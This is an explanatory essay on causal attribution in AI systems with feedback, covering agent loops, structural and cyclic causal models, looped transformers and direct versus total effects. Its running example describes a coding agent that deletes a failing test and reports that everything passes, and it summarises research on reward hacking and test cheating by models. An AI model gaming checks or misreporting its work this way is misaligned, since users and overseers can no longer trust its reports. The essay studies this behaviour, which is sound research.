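# Attributing causes in AI systems with feedback, from chain-of-thought to agent loops

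## Feedback in language models and what it means to name a cause

Causal attribution means finding out which part of a system produced a particular behaviour. For a program that takes an input, computes once and stops, this can in principle be done simply by changing something in the input, running the program again and comparing the results. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, rarely stop after one computation. Their output becomes part of their later input, which is called a feedback loop. After a few dozen rounds, most of a model's input is text that it wrote or brought about.

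### How output becomes input

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. A neural network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text, repeating until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. The network has no memory of its own between rounds, so token 50 can influence token 500 only through the text.

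At the smallest scale, the feedback loop runs inside a single answer. Many models write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. A wrong sentence early in the trace stays in the input for every later sentence.

When a model can use tools, the feedback loop also includes the results of the commands it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to run a command. If it requests a command, the agent program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. One user message can set off hundreds of these calls.

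The widest loop passes through whatever the agent program stores. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as "Loop(LLM + Harness)", where the harness is the tools, memory and reusable skills around the model. A file that the agent edited on Monday is still there on Friday, when the conversation that led to the edit is gone. The record can also change form within one conversation. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model continues from that list.

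### Why did it delete the failing test?

One example is a coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. A user asks it to repair a function that reads dates and to make all the tests pass. Each step consists of one decision and its result. At step 3, the agent misreads the documentation and concludes that a two-digit year always belongs to the present century. Its later edits rely on this conclusion. One test, which expects "87" to mean 1987, fails at step 8 and keeps failing. At step 19, the same error appears for the fifth time. At step 20, the agent deletes the test and reports that everything passes.

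The details are invented, but the behaviour is real. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) opens with a developer's complaint that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

What the model did at step 20 has several possible causes. The prompt asked for passing tests rather than correct code. Without the misreading at step 3, the test might have passed. The fifth identical error message is another candidate. So is the decision at step 20 itself, since the model could have stopped and told the user about the problem given exactly the same text.

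Each of these has experimental support. For the prompt, Zhong and colleagues built coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, strict instructions to stop and explain when a test looked wrong lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. For the last decision, they gave agents a phrase that hands the task to a human and ends the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on a harder set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

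For early mistakes, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the dull job of keeping a running sum and falsified the record of the models' own previous answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason before answering escaped the effect. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, are less reassuring. With wrong answers in the conversation, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on spatial reasoning problems and 40% worse on coding, and Gemini had a reasoning budget. The two findings may be compatible, because a running sum is easy to check afresh and a failed program is not. Still, they give no ground for assuming that a reasoning trace cancels the effect of earlier mistakes. (The evidence on misleading tool results comes from experiments with repeated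 rounds, below.)

All four answers can be true of the same run. Each refers to a different possible change: another prompt, another reading at step 3, another error message, or another choice at the end. Causal modelling has a vocabulary for stating such changes exactly.

### Intervention, confounding and counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving what that variable is computed from. For the coding agent, let Hₜ be the history in the prompt at step t, Aₜ the action the model chooses, Oₜ the result that comes back, and Wₜ the state of the files. Then:

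- Aₜ = f(Hₜ, Uₜ), where f is the model with its sampler and Uₜ is the randomness in the draw
- Oₜ = g(Aₜ, Wₜ), the output of the command
- Wₜ₊₁ = h(Aₜ, Wₜ), the files after the command
- Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ followed by Aₜ and Oₜ

Every variable carries a step number, so nothing here depends on itself, unlike in the equilibrium models of the next section.

An **intervention** sets one variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as overriding the normal equation for that variable while leaving the other equations unchanged. An investigator could replace the equation for O₁₉ with the fixed value "all tests passed" and let the agent continue. If agents then delete the test less often, the error message was a cause of the deletion.

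Looking through logs for runs in which the tests happened to pass at step 19 differs from making them pass, because of **confounding**, which means that two variables share a cause. Suppose that in a thousand logs, agents delete tests far more often after writing "this test looks wrong". A faulty test would prompt both the sentence and the deletion, so this pattern could appear even if the sentence had no influence. Feedback makes confounding common, since the history feeds into every later action. The misreading at step 3 shapes both the error message at step 19 and, directly, the decision at step 20. A correlation between the message and the decision therefore mixes the influence of the message with that of the misreading.

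A **counterfactual** is about one run that has already happened. Would this agent have deleted the test if the output at step 19 had been different, given everything that occurred in the run, including its random draws? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the underlying idea of cause as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". An intervention followed by fresh sampling gives the odds over many possible continuations, but it does not settle what this run would have done.

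Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the sampler draws new random numbers, the text may change topic and thank the user for the question. With the original random numbers, the answer becomes purple, the colour of lavender. To make the draws reusable, they write the sampler as a fixed rule. It scores each candidate token by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest score. Applying this rule to the changed probabilities with the same random numbers gives the counterfactual token.

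As the paper acknowledges, different sampling rules can produce exactly the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the answer depends partly on which rule the sampler uses. An advantage of the Gumbel rule is that the original token stays if a change makes it more likely relative to the alternatives. If nobody saved the random numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers them from the generated text. However, the token may not be the right unit for an agent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that token-level counterfactuals make it harder to keep meaning consistent, and for an action such as "delete this file", the meaning matters more than the exact tokens.

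### Why scoring the prompt is not enough

Input attribution is an older family of methods for finding which parts of the input mattered most for an output. The most direct version, as described in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page, is to remove each token in turn, run the model again and record how far the probability of the output drops.

For a system that computes once, such scores can be quite dependable. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested them on classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they perturbed the data, the ranking of important words held fairly steady for a simple statistical model (a rank correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). For agents, they had GPT-5 mark six kinds of fault in the complete records of 50 airline customer-service runs. Losing track of the state of the task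 appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. A standard attribution method applied to these marks could rank the faults by how strongly they were associated with failure, but could not locate where a given run went wrong.

The conclusion is right, but the experiment supports it less than the abstract suggests. The six yes-or-no marks for each run don't record where in the run anything happened, so no method could have found the location from them. The comparison also didn't score the text of the agent's actual prompts. The abstract's claim that lost state "reduces success probability by 49%" describes a correlation. The proportions work out to 6 successes in 16 runs with the fault, against 25 in 34 without it. A confusing customer could have caused both the fault and the failure, and the paper's limitations section describes its conclusions as mainly correlational.

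The stronger objection comes from the structure of the loop. By step 20 the coding agent's prompt might hold 30,000 tokens, of which the user wrote 30 and steps 1 to 19 produced nearly all the rest. The misreading from step 3 might reappear in other words at steps 9, 12 and 16. If we remove the original sentence and keep everything else as recorded, the probability of deletion might fall only from 60% to 58%, because three restatements remain. If we instead correct the sentence at step 3 and let the agent continue from there, the restatements never appear, the test may well pass, and the deletion rate might be 5%. (These numbers are made up but plausible.) The attribution score correctly measures the sentence's effect on one model call, but it is a poor guide to how the run reached that point.

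Attribution methods designed for agents can share the restriction. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal a recorded history to the model piece by piece and measure how much each piece raises the log-probability of the final action. In their opening example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The method gives the highest score to a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings in the past. This is useful, and because the memory came from outside the run, no earlier step of the run needs explaining. If the highest score had gone to a sentence the agent wrote at step 16, we would also need to explain why the agent wrote it, and the method can't do that because it holds the recorded history fixed.

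### Behaviour that takes several rounds

Some behaviour is hard to see in any single call to a model. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. Researchers had mostly seen it during training, which adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, which needs no training. They had a language model repeatedly revise tweets for engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic.

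That summary comes from Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a different group whose first author is also named Pan. Their own experiment isolates the loop better. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays over five rounds of editing, while human annotators graded the same essays by the same rubric. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, but the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-3.5 was apparently not just a poor judge, because its scores stayed close to the humans' when it graded each essay without the earlier dialogue. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between judge and humans was no longer statistically significant, so the shared history was causing the gap. GPT-4 showed a milder effect, and the paper suggested that stronger models might be less susceptible.

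False feedback still misleads stronger models. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that some of the feedback was false. All six models they tried, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over the rounds, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved with the original tests. Crude tricks such as hard-coding the expected output were relatively rare. More often, a model reinterpreted the problem so that the false test made sense.

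The decline differed between models. GPT-5 tended to satisfy the latest test result and then undo the change when a correct result arrived, while Claude's errors more often accumulated. An attribution score for a single round might well point to the error message in both cases and not show this difference. Training also affects the number of such errors. In Qwen3 8B, a small model, reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised it from 229 to 855, and adding false feedback to the training data brought it down to 85.

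Zhong and colleagues count the cheating in their impossible tasks as in-context reward hacking too. They found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. This modest increase suggests that an agent that deletes a test at step 20 might quite often have cheated on its first attempt.

### Rerunning the past

Economists have studied feedback for far longer than computer scientists have worked on agents. For example, prices and wages affect each other. Economists usually have only one recorded history in which both moved together, and they can't rerun a national economy from an earlier date with a different interest rate.

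An investigator who has a language model's weights can restart an agent's run from an earlier point, even months later. They can copy the model, restore the files, change the error message at step 19 and let the agent continue a hundred times, then do the same with the message unchanged. The unchanged runs are needed for comparison because reruns differ from one another even when nothing is altered. Codex suits this method well because, as Bolin explains, it sends the whole history with every request, so the server needs no record of earlier ones. Repeating the same random draws also takes little storage. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random-number generator, a few integers per token, and regenerate the draws when they need them.

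The advantage has limits. Web pages change and colleagues edit files, so it is harder to replay an agent run faithfully than to rerun the model alone. When the model is hosted, outside investigators also cannot see part of the loop. Codex receives condensed versions of long conversations and some of the model's reasoning as encrypted blocks. Investigators can send such a block back to the model but cannot change a sentence inside it.

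## Modelling the loop: step by step in time, or as an equilibrium

In the equations for the coding agent, every variable has a step number. This makes them an unrolled model, in which each quantity has a separate copy for each step and every arrow points from an earlier step to a later one. An equilibrium model has no step numbers and describes the values at which a loop settles. In such a model, two quantities may each depend on the other. Economists were already arguing in the 1950s about whether this circular dependence makes sense as causation, and most of their arguments also apply to AI systems.

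### A dispute among economists

In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo helped found the statistics of simultaneous equations. In a market, the price affects how much people buy, and how much they buy affects the price, so economists write an equation for each effect and solve the two together. The Swedish statistician Herman Wold thought this obscured the causal order. He argued that sellers set a price, buyers respond, and sellers then revise the price, so a causal model should compute one variable after another. Economists call such a model recursive. In a debate with Haavelmo at Uppsala in 1954, Wold complained that the rationale for "mixing causal relations with identities or equilibrium relations" remained obscure.

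Haavelmo's paper for the meeting, *Structural Models and Econometrics*, was first published in 2015. It interprets each structural equation through a conceivable experiment. For example, a demand equation gives the quantity people would buy if someone fixed the price and kept incomes and other prices constant. The equation keeps this meaning even if nobody fixes prices in the actual market, so a model can combine several such equations.

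Haavelmo also argued that time lags don't remove every difficulty. In a small model in the appendix, sellers set the price first and buyers respond afterwards, but a newspaper report of a threatened war influences both. Although the model is recursive, the relation between prices and purchases in such data differs from what an experiment with fixed prices would show. Similarly, knowing the order of the steps in an agent's log doesn't rule out confounding.

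### Retries and errors

A small example shows how the two kinds of model relate. Suppose that an agent retries when errors remain and that retries remove errors. Let x be the number of retries above the agent's usual level, and y the number of remaining errors above the usual level. Then:

- x = 0.8y + u
- y = −0.8x + v

Here u stands for everything else that affects retries, such as an instruction to be persistent, and v for everything else that affects errors, such as the difficulty of the task. Each extra error prompts 0.8 of a retry, and each extra retry removes 0.8 of an error. (The numbers are invented.)

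A harder task corresponds to u = 0 and v = 1. Putting the first equation into the second gives y = −0.64y + 1, so y = 1/1.64 = 0.61. A task that would otherwise add one error therefore adds 0.61 of an error once the retries take effect.

The unrolled version is xₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + u and yₜ = −0.8xₜ + v. In the first round the agent has seen no extra errors yet, so y is 1. This error prompts 0.8 of a retry, which removes 0.64 of an error and leaves 0.36. The agent then sees fewer errors and retries less, so y rises to 0.77. These values of y are the running totals of 1 − 0.64 + 0.41 − 0.26 + ..., and they approach 0.61.

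The two methods agree here, but other coefficients give different results:

| Retries per error | Change in errors per retry | Solution for y | y in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.61 | 1, 0.36, 0.77, 0.51, ... |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... |
| 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.39 | 1, −0.56, 1.88, −1.94, ... |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.78 | 1, 2.56, 5.00, 8.82, ... |

With 1.25 and −1.25, the equations still have exactly one solution, but the process swings ever more widely around it. The last row, in which retries add errors, is worse because the equations imply that a harder task leaves fewer errors, while the process produces more of them without limit.

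Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the general forms. Let X be the vector of variables, B the matrix of coefficients and ε the vector of outside influences, so that X = BX + ε. If I − B is invertible, where I is the identity matrix, the only solution is X = (I − B)⁻¹ε. For a loop of two variables with coefficients a and b, the inverse exists as long as ab is not 1. Running the loop step by step from zero instead produces the sum ε + Bε + B²ε + ... The process converges to the solution from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For two variables, this means ab lies between −1 and 1.

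The condition for convergence depends on how the variables adjust as well as on the loop's coefficients. Ni also considers variables that adjust continuously, each at a rate proportional to its distance from the value its equation gives. Convergence then requires only that every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. In the third row of the table the eigenvalues are 1.25i and −1.25i, whose real parts are zero, so a continuously adjusting loop with these coefficients does settle at 0.39. An agent that reacts in full to every error report overshoots the equilibrium, while one that adjusts gradually can reach it. Observing a loop only after it has settled doesn't show which process it followed.

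The derivation also assumes that ε stays fixed while the loop settles. This is reasonable if ε represents the difficulty of a task, but wrong if it represents the randomness in a language model's sampler, which draws new random numbers for every token. If u and v are independent with variance 1, the equilibrium formula gives y a variance of 0.61, but the variance is 2.78 if the loop draws u and v afresh in every round. The average of y is the same in both cases, so an equilibrium model can correctly predict an agent's average number of errors and still understate the variance by a factor of more than four.

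### When the simultaneous model is a good approximation

If influences take time, as Wold held, a simultaneous model can at best approximate a lagged one. Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, doubted that a short lag makes the approximation safe. The article, which Strotz described as exploratory, argues that the correct method for estimating a lagged model doesn't approach the correct method for a simultaneous one as the lag shrinks to zero.

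The retries loop gives an idea of why. In the simultaneous model, the formula for the probability of the data contains the factor |1 − ab|, here 1.64, because the loop squeezes the outside influences into a narrower range. A lagged model computes each value from earlier ones, so its factor is 1 however short the lag. (The bias that feedback causes in ordinary regressions is a related problem, discussed below.)

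Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, found a way to make the approximation work. Economists seldom observe a variable at an instant. Their data are mostly averages or totals over a period, and many reactions can take place within one period. Fisher divided the period into n short rounds, kept the outside influences constant and averaged the equations of all the rounds. In the notation used above, the result is:

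X̄ = BX̄ + ε + B(X at the start − X at the end)/n

Without the last term, this is the simultaneous model for the averages. The term disappears as n grows, whatever the starting point, exactly when no eigenvalue of B has an absolute value above 1 and none equals 1. This requirement is slightly weaker than the condition for convergence. For example, with coefficients of 1 and −1, errors alternate between 1 and 0 forever, but their average is the solution, 0.5.

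For an agent, n is the number of rounds in a run, which may be small. With the original coefficients, y averages 0.66 over 5 rounds and 0.61 over 50. The equilibrium model is therefore accurate for long runs but about 9% off for a run of 5 rounds.

Fisher's strictest requirement is that the parts of a model also pass the test on their own. To study a wage freeze, for example, an economist deletes the wage equation and treats wages as given. The remaining equations then serve as a model of an economy with frozen wages, so they have to pass too. Fisher tried this on a 23-equation version of the Klein-Goldberger model of the American economy. The full model passed, but 34 of about 140 parts failed, and all 34 contained the equations for working hours and for the number of employees. This suggested a problem with those two equations, although about 50 other parts containing both passed.

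Fisher guessed that the model had at most 4,000 parts worth testing. Steuert (1974), in *Generating Submodels of a Simultaneous Equation Model*, found 25,565 with a better search program. Nearly half of the 1,910 test results tallied were failures. In models of agents, too, equations that each fit the data well can still form a loop that couldn't exist.

### Causal models with cycles

Fisher's concern about parts of a model reappears in the modern theory of cyclic structural causal models. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, build this theory around **unique solvability**: for practically every value of the outside influences, the equations must have exactly one solution. Models without cycles always have this property, since one can compute the variables in order. With a cycle there may be no solution, as in x₁ = x₂ + e² and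 x₂ = x₁, which contradict each other unless e is zero. There may also be several. If the first equation is x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e² instead, both variables can equal e or both can equal −e, and the model doesn't determine which. (Loops with several end states have their own section below.)

An intervention can also destroy a solution that existed before. Bongers and colleagues give this example:

- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
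- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Here x₁ and x₂ can be read as the lengths of the messages that two agents send each other, with each agent matching the other, and x₃ as a limit that pushes back when messages get long. The three equations have a solution. But if x₃ is fixed at 1, the first two equations together require x₁ = x₁ + 1 + e₁ + e₂, which is impossible unless e₁ + e₂ happens to equal −1. The limit no longer responds to message length, so the lengths drift without bound. Fisher's test would have caught this, because the subsystem of x₁ and x₂ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Models that are uniquely solvable for every subset of their variables avoid the problem, since they keep that property under any intervention.

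The retries loop is uniquely solvable in this stronger sense, so its interventions are well defined. Forcing one extra retry replaces the equation for x and leaves y = −0.8x + v, so errors fall by 0.8. As Ni explains, fixing a variable cuts the path through which the loop would have affected it. Encouraging retries by raising u by 1 has a smaller effect, because the agent retries less as errors disappear, so x rises by only 0.61 and y falls by 0.49.

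Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, answer Wold's objection most directly, by deriving cyclic equations from a process in which every influence takes time. They start with one differential equation per variable, which gives the rate of change of variable i as fᵢ. At equilibrium all the rates are zero, which leaves the equations 0 = f₁, 0 = f₂ and so on. Each equation must be labelled with the variable whose rate it described, because an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation, and without the labels we couldn't tell which one to replace.

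If the system settles into a single state, both when left alone and under the relevant interventions, solving each equation for its own variable gives a structural causal model. Fisher had made a similar point about labelling equations by variable, arguing that the consumption equation belongs to consumption because it describes people deciding how much to consume.

The derivation works for one of their examples, a set of weights connected by springs. Friction brings the weights to rest, and the resting position of each depends on its neighbours, so the arrows between them run both ways. It doesn't work for a standard model of rabbits and wolves, because although the equations for zero change have a solution with both species present, the populations circle around it forever. Even when the derivation works, the result omits how quickly the system settles.

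### Reading independence from a graph with cycles

Causal graphs can also be used to predict which variables should be statistically independent. The standard rule is **d-separation**. Two variables can be associated if an open path connects them. Holding constant a common cause, or a middle link in a chain of arrows, blocks the path. A variable where two arrows meet blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is held constant.

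This rule can give a wrong answer in a cycle. Suppose the strength of both reactions varies between projects, so that x = sy + e₁ and y = −rx + e₂, where s is how readily the agent retries, r is how well retries work, and s, r, e₁ and e₂ are independent of one another. Among projects with the same x and the same y, does knowing s provide any information about r?

The two paths between s and r are s → x → y ← r and s → x ← y ← r. Each includes x or y as a link in a chain, so d-separation predicts that s and r are independent. But the probability formula for x and y now contains the factor 1 + sr, the counterpart of 1.64 in the original loop. This factor can't be written as a function of s times a function of r, so s and r are associated.

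Forré and Mooij (2017), in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, introduced a more cautious rule, **σ-separation**. It uses strongly connected components, which are groups of variables that all influence one another, directly or indirectly. Holding a variable in the middle of a chain constant blocks the path only if the path follows an arrow from that variable to one outside its component. In the example, the arrow from x leads to y, which is in the same component, so the path stays open and the rule doesn't predict independence. They also proved that σ-separation is equivalent to d-separation in a suitably modified graph, so it can be checked with existing methods for d-separation.

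The cautious rule isn't always necessary. Bongers and colleagues list cases in which d-separation remains valid as long as each component has a unique solution, including linear models with continuous noise and models with discrete variables. Claassen and Mooij (2023) point out in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* that σ-separation is too weak for these cases and misses independences that hold. The retries loop with fixed coefficients is linear, so d-separation works for it. The loop became nonlinear when the strengths s and r were made variables.

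### Choosing a model for an AI system

Ordinary text generation needs no equilibrium model. Later tokens never influence earlier ones, so the unrolled equations describe the process exactly. The same is true of an agent run with a complete log, which must include any changes to files and web pages that later steps read. When such a log exists, there is little reason to use any other model. An equilibrium model of the agent that deleted a failing test would contain the average numbers of edits and errors, but it could not represent the misreading at step 3.

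Equilibrium models are more useful when the data no longer show the order of events. A company may have kept only the total retries, errors and minutes for each run, or a monitoring system may record a service only after it has settled. Mooij and colleagues give the same general advice, which is to use the dynamic model if there are measurements over time and to consider the equilibrium model if there are only snapshots. Someone who relies on totals should still check in a few complete runs that the loop settles, because a total would hide an alternation like GPT-5's in the experiments with false test results.

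Some neural networks are defined by an equilibrium. The output of a deep equilibrium model is the state z that satisfies z = F(z, input), where F is a block of layers. A closely related design, the looped transformer, applies the same block several times before it produces each token. This loop runs within the computation of one token, so we may need to describe that computation as an equilibrium but unroll the text the same model writes step by step.

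At such a fixed point, implicit differentiation gives the effect of a small change without stepping through the loop again. Let J be the response of the block's output to its own previous state, and K its direct response to some parameter θ. If θ changes by a small amount dθ, the change in the state, dz, satisfies dz = J dz + K dθ, so dz = (I − J)⁻¹K dθ. This is the total effect, including all feedback through the loop. For the retries loop, J is the matrix B, and the formula again gives 0.61.

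*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to reduce the computing resources needed for training. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the total effect equals K + JK + J²K + ..., and the error from truncating this sum shrinks geometrically with the number of terms kept.

All of this requires the network to be near a fixed point, and some looped models aren't. Huang and colleagues describe a test in which later tokens read only the stored results from the last loop of the earlier tokens, instead of those from every loop. If the states have stopped changing, the last loop's results should be enough. This replacement barely changed the looped model Huginn's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, but the accuracy of another looped model, Ouro, collapsed.

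The effect of the replacement depends on training as well as design. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters at a fixed number of loops, the replacement cut its accuracy on the same problems from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models trained with varying numbers of loops, under a schedule learned during training, stayed within 0.4 points of their average score across benchmarks.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal states of four models for 128 loops. The states settled quickly in three of the models but kept drifting in Ouro. In the three that settled, each layer reached its own fixed state, so every loop went through the same sequence of states.

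Part of the explanation is input injection, feeding the original input into the block again at every loop. Without it, the linear part of the update multiplies the old state by exactly 1, and disturbances never fade. In three converted models that use injection, the spectral radius of this linear part was between 0.45 and 0.52. The calculation ignores the nonlinear part of the network, so it supports the explanation without proving that the models must settle. Injection is not always enough, since randomly initialised networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers were unstable even with it. A model can also stop after four loops without settling. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of looped transformers, likewise distinguishes halting from convergence.

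Even when a network does settle, its final state contains little information about how it got there. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that several common tests become uninformative at a fixed point. Skipping a loop has no effect there, successive loops look alike, and attribution graphs from different loops agree, whatever the network computed earlier. They trained 64 small looped transformers that all had perfect accuracy on inputs of familiar length but ranged from 0% to 100% on longer ones. In the 50 models with enough data for the skipping test, removing a loop never made a correct answer wrong, so the test couldn't distinguish models that handled longer inputs well from those that didn't.

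Their alternative is to unroll the loop and record when the answer at each position stops changing. On tasks that ask for the running product of a sequence, later positions took steadily longer to settle. Models trained with as many loops as positions solved one position per loop. When the researchers replaced the state at one position partway through, the disruption spread along the sequence at the speed they had measured, which supports this reading.

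Unrolling also showed that some of the networks had only appeared to settle. In one group, average accuracy on 32-item sequences reached 97% after 16 loops, then fell to 78% after 48.

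## Choosing which effect to measure

An unrolled model orders the events of a run but doesn't determine which effect to measure. After changing one step, we can keep the later text as recorded, or have the model regenerate it with either new random draws or the original ones. All three methods measure a real effect of the step, but the effects can differ in size and sign.

### An early error and a check

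Suppose a model works on a hard problem in three steps. It either makes an early error or avoids it, then it may check its work, and then it gives an answer. Let E be 1 if the error occurs and C be 1 if the model checks. The probability of a check is 0.2 + 0.5E, and the probability of a wrong answer is 0.6 + 0.3E − 0.6C. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | Wrong without a check | Wrong with a check | Probability of a check | Wrong overall |
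|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early error | 60% | 0% | 20% | 48% |
| Early error | 90% | 30% | 70% | 48% |

The **direct effect** of the error is 0.3, because the error makes a wrong answer 30 percentage points more likely whether or not there is a check. The **total effect** also includes the error's effect through checking. The error raises the probability of a check by 0.5, and a check lowers the probability of a wrong answer by 0.6, so the total effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.

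Both numbers are right. The direct effect compares runs in which the model checks equally often, while the total effect compares runs in which it checks more often after an error.

A developer deciding whether to train the model to avoid early errors would want the total effect, since fewer early errors won't mean fewer wrong answers as long as the model keeps checking. An auditor would want the direct effect, since it shows the harm that will appear if someone removes the check to save time. A researcher studying how the model works would want both, because a total effect of 0 doesn't distinguish an error that the check corrects from one that influences nothing.

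The indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through the check, here −0.3. It can't be reported as a share of the total effect here, because the total is 0. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that this share can exceed 1 when the effects along the two paths have opposite signs.

Opposing paths also occur in real models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gave models hints towards particular answers and measured how much of the hints' influence passed through the reasoning trace. For Qwen3-32B, this indirect effect was consistently negative when the hint was placed in metadata.

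### Keeping or regenerating the later text

For step t of an agent's run, let a be the recorded action, a′ an alternative and Y the outcome. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of the step as:

E[Y with a′ − Y with a | recorded history before step t]

The total effect of choosing one action over another is the difference in outcome when the agent makes all its later decisions anew. An investigator can estimate it by continuing many runs from each action. Restarting the whole task measures a different effect, because it discards the recorded history. The estimate can also take a lot of computation. In 499 episodes in which coding agents had to find the relevant files, He and colleagues found the effects of single steps too weak to locate with a feasible number of replays.

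*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) obtains the alternative action by resampling from the model with the same history. If the model always chooses the same action at that point, the measured effect is 0, even if the outcome depends heavily on that action. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action. If it never did, the investigator has to force a different action to measure the effect.

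For the direct effect, the later steps keep their recorded values:

E[Y | a′, recorded later steps] − E[Y | a, recorded later steps]

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate such effects within a reasoning trace. They remove one piece of text at a time, compute how the log-probability of each later piece changes, then fit a linear equation for each piece. The model generates no new text, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the trace.

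This approach is weak when the recorded text no longer fits the changed step. In one of Mahale's examples, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. After the earlier step is changed, the system would produce the recorded later step only 10% of the time. The direct effect is still well defined, but it describes a rare situation.

Chatzi and colleagues measured both effects in descriptions of fictional people written by Llama 3 8B. Each description gave the person's sex, then attributes such as marital status and occupation, then income. Changing the sex and keeping the attributes in between gave the direct effect on income, while letting the model rewrite those attributes gave the total effect. Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more between people. The men and women in the original descriptions had the same median income, so simply comparing the two groups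 would have missed both effects.

### Changing what the agent sees but not its files

An agent's past reaches it through the text in its prompt and through the files it has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose isolating the text. The investigator restores the agent's files and tools as they were at step t, edits only the history in the prompt, and lets the agent continue. With h for the recorded history, h′ for the edited one and w for the state of the files, this measures:

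E[Y | h′, w] − E[Y | h, w]

This is a direct effect of what the agent is shown, given the files as they are. (It requires a restored state that really matches the original, which needs its own test.)

This design suits some questions well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved the same wrong claims from a model's own thoughts to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The experiment changed only the apparent source of the claims, so no conflict with any files could arise.

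This design works less well for the agent that deleted a failing test. If we correct the step 3 misreading in the prompt at step 20, the files still contain the edits it led to. The agent then sees a correct history alongside code that contradicts it, which would not happen in an ordinary run. If the agent still deletes the test, the misreading may have caused the deletion through the files. To measure the misreading's total effect, we need to either go back to step 3 or change the history and the files together.

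Files can have a large influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in turn. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began from a correct repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier tasks.

### Keeping an idea out of the whole run

If we delete a sentence and regenerate the text after it, the model may express the same idea two sentences later. An effect near 0 could then mean either that the idea has no influence or that it came back every time.

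Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore compute two scores for each sentence in a reasoning trace. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. The ordinary score compares outcomes with the sentence present to outcomes after the model has written something different in its place:

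D[p(outcome | different sentence here) ‖ p(outcome | original sentence)]

The stricter score counts only continuations in which nothing similar ever reappears:

D[p(outcome | idea absent from here to the end) ‖ p(outcome | original sentence)]

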